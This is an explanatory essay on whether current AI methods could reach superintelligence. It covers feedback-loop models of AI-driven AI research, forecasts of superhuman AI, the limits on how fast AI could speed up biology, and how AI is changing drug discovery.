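The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both expect researchers to add something to today's methods. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, report a fairly broad consensus that these methods are not enough even for AGI. They expect researchers to add what is missing, such as continual learning and better memory. LeCun thinks the addition will have to replace much more of the existing system.

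The claim that current training is enough is hard to test because the meaning of "current training" keeps changing. In 2020 it would have meant pretraining on text. Developers have since added human feedback, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and long reasoning. If they add continual learning next year and it works, optimists and sceptics could still disagree about whether the current approach succeeded or needed a new idea.

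Genewein and colleagues try to separate "evolutions" of the current approach from "paradigm shifts", but they list models of how the world works under both headings, so the boundary is unclear even in their report. If a future system combined a language model with the kind of world model LeCun proposes, supporters and critics of the current approach could both reasonably claim to have been right.

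The claim that more computing power and data are enough can be tested only if the methods are fixed in advance. For example, the claim could specify a transformer that learns from text and then from problems with checkable answers, and whose weights don't change after release. Only the amount of computing power and data could grow. This version is probably false for superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, since many important tasks have results that can't be checked reliably and some require learning on the job. A looser version would allow any large neural network and any training methods researchers invent. It is more likely to be true, but the scaling trends of the past decade provide much less support for it because it is a prediction about future research.

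## AI that does AI research, and when forecasters expect superhuman systems

If superintelligence requires ideas that nobody has had yet, AI systems might supply some of them. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. A strong enough loop could take AI from human level to far beyond it within a few years, while a weak one would add only a little to the existing trend. Forecasts of superhuman AI depend heavily on how strong forecasters expect this loop to be, and on what they count as superhuman.

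### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. His argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
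4. Each new machine could do the same, so there would be an explosion, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", a line quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

The first step is a prediction, and it is stronger than the argument needs, because a system that was excellent at AI research but hopeless at law or poetry could still start the loop. The second step is hard to dispute, although building a machine also takes factories and experiments. The third is reasonable if people designed the first machine by themselves, because a better designer should be able to improve on their work.

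The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or the loop runs short of a necessary input.

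### A model of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that $A$ doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The growth rate of $A$ is

$$g_A \propto R^{m} A^{-b}$$

- $R$ is research effort.
- $m$ is the return to more effort. If $m$ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort doubles the growth rate.
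- $b$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If $b$ is 1 and effort stays the same, doubling $A$ halves the growth rate.

When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. In farming, computer chips and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. If AI does all the research, $R$ can grow with $A$, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest case $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

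$$g_A \propto A^{m-b}$$

For example, if $m - b$ is +0.1, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by about 7%. The doublings then come faster and faster, and on paper $A$ becomes infinite in about 15 times as long as the first doubling took. If $m - b$ is −0.1, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Even in the first case, growth would not look much like an explosion for a long time, because $A$ would have to double ten times, a thousandfold improvement, before the growth rate doubled. The formula also can't hold forever. Genewein and colleagues expect practical obstacles to slow growth long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when.

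*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimates of $r$, the ratio $m/b$. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If $r$ stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

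The estimates of $r$ are shaky. Researchers have measured effort in language AI partly by counting published papers on language processing, which leaves out useful work from other areas of AI. Some plausible values of $r$ are also below 1.

The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks who have long warned about the dangers of AI. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who signed in a personal capacity. The last three know the subject well, but their employers benefit if investors expect rapid progress. However, the paper also asks governments to monitor automated AI research and prepare to constrain it, which those employers might find inconvenient.

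### What could weaken the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as for running the systems themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the supply of chips is fixed, a larger number of AI researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

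Suppose research effort in the model depends equally on AI labour, $A$, and on computing power for experiments, $E$, so that $R = \sqrt{A \times E}$. If $E$ is fixed, doubling $A$ raises $R$ by only 41%, and the exponent falls from $m - b$ to $m/2 - b$. With assumed values of $m = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, it falls from +0.2 to −0.3, which means that progress slows down, whereas it would have accelerated if the same AI researchers could run unlimited experiments.

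The outcome depends on how large the experiments have to be. Scaling laws let researchers use small models to predict how some changes will work in large ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. But other ideas may work only at a large scale. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, Chan and colleagues say, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an explosion.

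Time is another limit, because a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the time each round of the loop takes has a major effect and that researchers have neglected it. If each round takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. Progress could still speed up dramatically without heading towards infinity at a fixed date. Developers could shorten some rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

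Tasks that AI can't do could also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% still took people as long as before, research would become at most ten times faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that ends once it has made the easy gains.

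Finally, AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to start in areas where results are quick to check, such as software and mathematics. Progress there might later spread elsewhere, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from far less data. Until then, an intelligence explosion as the model defines it might do little for medicine.

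### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published an index of Claude's role in the company's AI research. It rates tasks from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without a person. Claude "leads" a task at AL4, doing most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks of a task under close direction.

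IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic therefore used Claude to measure Claude's usefulness. A high score also helps sell Claude and supports the company's warnings about fast progress, so it would be better if outsiders could repeat the measurement.

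The 26% figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster research gets. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, since Claude helps with most of the rest, or lower, since people have to supervise it and correct its mistakes. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress.

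Employees tend to report larger effects. Technical workers surveyed by METR put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times. These estimates deserve some suspicion, because in a 2025 METR experiment, AI made experienced programmers slower although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much AI helps them.

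OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. OpenAI defined the milestone and measured its own progress towards it, and it has a financial interest in announcing success.

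*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an outside check in which researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing code is no longer the hardest part of research for AI.

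Results for AI on parts of the job are more encouraging. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one benchmark in 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had reached the top of that benchmark. In another Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, although workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

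In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam asks why all this help hasn't had a more visible effect, and argues that results on OpenAI's real research tasks have been flat. This is a serious objection to the claim that an explosion has already begun. It is a weaker objection to the claim that one could start later, because a model might do more and more of a difficult task before it can finish it, and because faster research takes time to produce a better model.

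### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the loop directly. In their model, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if

$$\frac{m}{b} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- $m/b$ is the same ratio as before. They set it to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
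- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much better algorithms improve AI's abilities. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on that index.

With these values, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If researchers went from getting no benefit from AI to working four times as fast, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The loop would then have a little under 60% of the required strength. To reach the threshold, researchers would have to become roughly ten times as fast over those 16 points.

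The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff and is probably too high, so the loop may be weaker. But 9% is an average, and the gain from the most recent points may be larger. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The result also depends heavily on $m/b$. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation can help identify what companies should measure, but it can't show with much confidence which side of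 the threshold they are on.

METR supported this work and employs its lead author. It doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to exaggerate their usefulness. But it exists to measure dangerous capabilities, and people will value its measurements more if they expect fast progress.

### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project is a small group that writes detailed forecasts of advanced AI. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes one plausible way automated research could lead quickly to superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting events. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The table also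 includes a target from OpenAI and a prediction by Clark.

| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, 2025 scenario | Superintelligence | Late 2027 |
| OpenAI, target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Clark | AI that could build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 |
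| FRI superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |

The dates are almost 90 years apart, but they are for different events. Metaculus counts a system as weakly general if it can, among other things, pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The first general AI must also assemble a model car, so part of the four-year difference between Metaculus's two dates is about robotics. FRI's definition doesn't require a robot, but AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the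 date.

FRI's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The typical expert gives about an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI has arrived by then, so a median date of 2050 implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Of the forecasts in the table, only the AI Futures scenario gives a date for superintelligence.

Wording can affect a forecast even when the event barely changes. In the AI Impacts survey, some researchers estimated when machines could perform tasks, and others estimated when machines could perform occupations, regardless of whether anyone would use the machines. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but they were 69 years apart. This gap is a reason not to take either date very literally.

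The singularity has already happened if it is defined loosely enough. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading AI developers believed the singularity had arrived, meaning that machines were beginning to accelerate their own development. Genewein and colleagues define the strict sense of the term as growth that would become infinite in a finite time. Anthropic's index is some evidence for the first kind of singularity but almost none for the second.

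Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Several of the early dates rely on extending recent trends. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures, 2026) estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings. That would take a little over two years at four months per doubling, or about four years at the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. Even then, the model would complete a year-long task only half the time. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI research projects lasting months are automated in mid-2028.

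Progress could be faster than these trends suggest if AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, or slower if chips or money run short. Clark and OpenAI's staff have an advantage over most of the surveyed researchers because they can see unpublished models, but they also have a financial interest in optimism.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Early predictions of human-level machines were far too optimistic. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The same year, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

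More recent forecasts have often been too cautious, at least about specific achievements. FRI says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI researchers have also revised their forecasts quickly. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gave 2060 as the date by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey a year later gave 2047.

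These errors don't cancel out, because a system can pass a test years before it can do the whole job the test represents. So experts may be underestimating future test scores and still be right that AGI is decades away. A forecast about the feedback loop itself, with a deadline soon enough to check, would be more informative. METR collected such forecasts in 2025, when it asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

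## What greater intelligence could speed up, and what it could not

Even if superintelligence arrived on the earliest of these dates, cures would not follow immediately. Cells would still take days to grow, and doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients got better. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that even with these delays, advanced AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

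### When more intelligence helps

In economics, an input's marginal return is the extra output gained by adding a little more of it and changing nothing else. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence this way and asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work for weeks by itself. It would run as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If the copies worked together well enough, they might meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

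Amodei names five things that could hold such a system back. Cells and animals develop at their own speed. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few experimental results to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have the same problem. Some systems are too chaotic for anybody to predict far ahead. Laws and habits can stop people from using a technology that works. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

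He thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and that these make each other worse. For example, a measurement of the proteins in a tissue may not show which cells they came from, because so much is happening at once. But he expects AI to weaken some of these limits over time. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or an instrument that collects the missing data.

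### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries would come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also began as small projects that nobody thought promising.

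His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. A cleverer researcher might have seen this sooner, but some of those years went into collecting data. In 2005 biologists compared CRISPR sequences with databases of other genetic sequences and discovered that the CRISPR sequences contain pieces of virus DNA. Those databases were tiny in the 1980s, so anyone who had the same idea then would have had very little to compare the sequences with.

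A new tool can also take years to lead to a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in 2023. If AI produced such tools ten times as often, the treatments would still come years later unless AI also sped up the work of developing them.

Amodei's prediction for cancer is ambitious even for a century of progress. He thinks death rates could fall by 95% or more. He notes that they have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 years and 95% in about 148 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which better laboratory research would not speed up.

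### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has repeated the prediction with varying caution. At an Anthropic event in June 2026, he agreed that biology is a "super messy evolved system" and said he was optimistic but could not be confident that AI would make sense of it, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*. In July he told the health publication STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he put this down to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around science.

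In August he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*). That month he also called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 10 November he told investors in a promotional video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (Financial Express).

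The July admission is consistent with the essay, whose 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. The November statement leaves out that condition. Its date is not new, since the essay already included the possibility of reaching these goals between about 2031 and 2036 if AI advanced quickly. But the phrase "relics of the past" goes further than the essay, in which some rare cancers might persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

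Amodei was also selling shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. Anthropic's prospectus, the formal document for investors, refers only to "potentially curing" these diseases. Amodei cautioned on the day of the listing that results were early and trials take time. Drug-industry executives mostly doubt the timetable, according to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*.

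### The bottleneck formula

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows what a tenfold speed-up requires:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

- $f$ is the share of a project's time that AI can shorten.
- $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes.

In a hypothetical ten-year project, AI can speed up 60% of the work. If it makes that part ten times as fast, six years shrink to about seven months. The other four years stay the same, so the project takes 4.6 years and is about 2.2 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would be 2.5 times as fast but would still take four years, only about seven months less than with the tenfold gain.

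The table gives the overall speed-up for other assumed values.

| Share AI can shorten | That part 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An overall tenfold speedup requires $f$ to be at least 90%. At exactly 90%, AI would have to do its part instantly, and at 95% it would have to do its part 19 times as fast.

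The dispute about AI in biology is largely about the size of $f$. Fortune (2026) describes plans for AI agents to take over the analysis, coordination and experimental tasks that slow laboratories down. An Anthropic executive quoted by Buntz said that research stalls at the keyboard, where scientists analyse their data. If that is right, $f$ is large. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues instead that many bottlenecks are physical. Biologists often can't predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a plant gene, so they have to insert the gene and test the result. Software that simulated a whole cell could replace some of these experiments, but researchers would need to run a great many experiments to build it.

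Automation could raise $f$. Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments, where it wants Claude to direct robots. But Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said automated lab work was in its "very early innings" and that real experiments would remain the final test in biology for a while, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*.

Better judgement can also save time without making any experiment faster, because a laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. The formula includes this saving only if the time lost to failed experiments counts towards $f$, so estimates of $f$ based only on desk work are too low.

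Clinical trials are the hardest part to shorten. OpenAI says they take nearly 7.5 years on average, so at that pace only one full set would fit into a decade. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. As a rule, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. He also notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. His argument is a good one when a treatment's effects are large and quick. But infections were so common in 2020 that the vaccine trials soon had enough cases to compare. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait to see who develops the disease.

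### Running experiments in parallel

Scientists can also produce results faster by running more experiments at once. The number of projects finished each year equals the number under way divided by the years each one takes. In the example above, each project takes 4.6 years instead of ten, so running 4.6 times as many at once would produce ten times as many results a year. It would also take 4.6 times as many laboratories, animals and patients, unless AI found ways to need fewer. Making more copies of an AI researcher is easy, but it would not increase the number of patients with a rare disease who could join a trial.

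Running more projects at once would not make any single project finish sooner, which matters when one discovery depends on another. Suppose a century of progress consists of ten projects that each used to take ten years and now take five. If the projects are unrelated, they can all run at once and finish within five years, but if each needs the result of the one before, only two can finish in a decade.

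Amodei's prediction therefore depends heavily on how much biological research can be done in parallel. He thinks many and perhaps most of the major discoveries are independent. His own examples leave some doubt, since mRNA vaccines and gene editing both rely on genome sequencing. He accepts that some delays are unavoidable, so he is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if experiments take a fixed time but there is almost no limit on how many can run at once.

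Researchers can sometimes save time by running follow-up experiments before they know which ones they will need. Suppose a question needs five year-long experiments in a row, each with a yes-or-no result that determines the next. A laboratory could run every possible experiment at the same time and have the answer after one year, but it would need 31 experiments instead of five. For ten steps, it would need 1,023. This works only if the researchers can list the possible results in advance and no experiment uses something that an earlier one produced, such as a new strain of mice.

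### Limits on any superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any system, however intelligent. Some of these limits hardly matter for medicine. No signal can travel faster than light, but light could travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, but today's chips use far more than that. Some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, but this is unlikely to prevent anyone from curing a disease.

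Time and matter are more serious limits. The physical world runs in real time, so when a simulation isn't precise enough, a researcher has to wait for the real experiment. Genewein and colleagues give living organisms, economies and the weather as examples of systems that can be hard to simulate precisely. Building things also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make.

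Observation has limits too, because no measurement is perfectly precise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and a forecast is useful only for a time

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

- $\delta_0$ is the error in the first measurement.
- $\Delta$ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
- $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow.

If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. More intelligence would not help much, because the measurements lack the necessary information. However, doctors can often control events they can't predict. Vaccination prevents measles even though nobody knows on which day an unvaccinated child will catch it.

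Computation can also be too slow. There are about 166 million ways to choose three drugs from a list of 1,000, and the number grows quickly with each drug added to the combination. For some problems, no known method is fast in every case. One is finding a protein's lowest-energy shape, even in simplified models. Yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, because they are not the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues make the general point that good approximate answers often take much less computation than the worst case suggests.

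Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that none of these limits settles whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. No known law of physics forbids repairing a body indefinitely, but there may be no practical way to do it.

Amodei is more hopeful and suggests that people could live to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. But he admits that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. His more relevant evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal with a backbone can live that long, but not that doctors could make a human do so.

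Testing would be slow as well. A trial that waited to see whether 60-year-olds reached 150 would last 90 years. To get an answer sooner, researchers would need a biological marker of ageing that stayed reliable even when drugs were designed to improve it.

### Economic growth and the pace of adoption

Anthropic's prospectus also calls AI a "powerful lever for economic growth", according to LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests*. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI could bring. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14%. Analysts at Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years.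 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), found it plausible that the economy could grow about ten times as fast as it does now, although they thought high confidence in this was unwarranted. Growth at that rate, about 30% a year, would multiply output almost fourteenfold in a decade.

The estimates differ mainly because they are about different kinds of AI. Acemoglu considered tools that make some existing tasks cheaper, and did not expect AI's scientific discoveries to add much within ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu considered AI that could replace human labour almost everywhere. Choosing between the estimates requires first judging how capable AI will become. By the bottleneck formula, much depends on the last few tasks that people must still do.

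Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. They argue that adoption limits the speed of change, because organisations have to alter how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

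This argument is strong for technologies that require people to reorganise their work. It is less convincing for AI that could do a whole job through the same computer and email account as a person, since an employer would have less to reorganise. Amodei argues that drugs are an exception because people generally use them once they exist. A doctor can prescribe a new pill without reorganising a hospital. But researchers have to adopt AI before it can help them develop new drugs, and two of the reasons Amodei gave STAT for the slow pace, researchers' ability to use AI and the infrastructure around them, are problems of adoption. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, finds the argument persuasive on some days, but notes that Anthropic is promising investors something much more ambitious.

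Invention may not be the main obstacle in energy either. Amodei includes energy among the fields that AI could improve, but he also cites nuclear power as a technology that works well and that regulation and misplaced fears have held back. A superintelligence could design a better reactor, but people would still have to agree to build it.

At the stock-market listing, Amodei said that advanced AI could help lift people out of poverty, according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. In an essay passage quoted by Sherwood News, he estimated that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The persistence of hepatitis C, which killed his father, suggests how hard that could be. Drugs that cure most cases became available in the early 2010s, a few years after his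 father died, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 50 million people still had chronic hepatitis C in 2022.

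## How drugs are found and tested, and what AI has changed

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market and can cost billions of dollars, according to figures from the American industry group PhRMA cited in CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Researchers first choose a drug target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug should act on. They design a compound that acts on it, test the compound in cells and animals, and then test it in people in three phases. Finally, a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. Nearly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. AI has sped up the early work, but there is little evidence so far that it has lowered the failure rate.

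### Choosing a target

A target is good if changing it with a drug makes patients better. In psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, an enzyme called TYK2 passes on some of the immune signals behind the inflammation, and drugs that block it clear many patients' skin. For many other diseases, nobody knows which proteins to block. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, says that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, as newmoney's *Novartis* reports, though this figure is a guess.

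Researchers look for targets by comparing the genes and proteins of sick and healthy people, and by switching genes off in cells to see what changes. AI can search far more of this data than a person can. Insilico Medicine, a company that builds its research around AI, used its software to identify the protein TNIK as a target for fibrosis, the scarring of tissue. Zuojun Xu, who leads the latest trial of the resulting drug, says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease. Mint reports that a team at the German company Bayer used AI to search 100 million patient records in a few days for the five diseases best suited to its gene-editing technology.

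Suggesting a target for a drug is much easier than showing that the target matters. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI helps chemists make better keys, but Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* explains that most drugs that fail in trials fit their target well and fail because it is the wrong target.

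Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat blocks an enzyme that helps make amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (Egan, Kost and colleagues, 2018) reported that the drug lowered amyloid in the fluid around the brain by more than half, but patients taking it declined no more slowly than those on placebo. Either amyloid was the wrong thing to lower or the drug came too late to help, and a molecule that fit the enzyme better would not have solved either problem.

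Cheaper drug design might even make companies less willing to try new targets, because designing another drug for a familiar target costs less than finding out whether acting on an unfamiliar one would treat a disease. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse.

Some newer systems propose explanations as well as targets. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, in which several language-model agents suggest hypotheses, criticise one another's suggestions and rank them in a tournament. The system proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is an early result, because many compounds that do this don't help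 patients.

It can also be hard to tell how much such a system contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic said Claude had helped make a biological discovery. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the enzyme system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If the group is right, Claude may still have added something, but it started from people's extensive earlier work, as OpenAI's agents did with the Navier–Stokes problem.

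### Designing a molecule

Once they have a target, chemists look for a compound that sticks to it and changes what it does. The compound also has to avoid affecting other proteins and last long enough in the body to work. Knowing the target's shape helps, because the compound has to fit into it.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind trained it on shapes that experimenters had already found. To make a prediction, it compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, which narrows the possible shapes.

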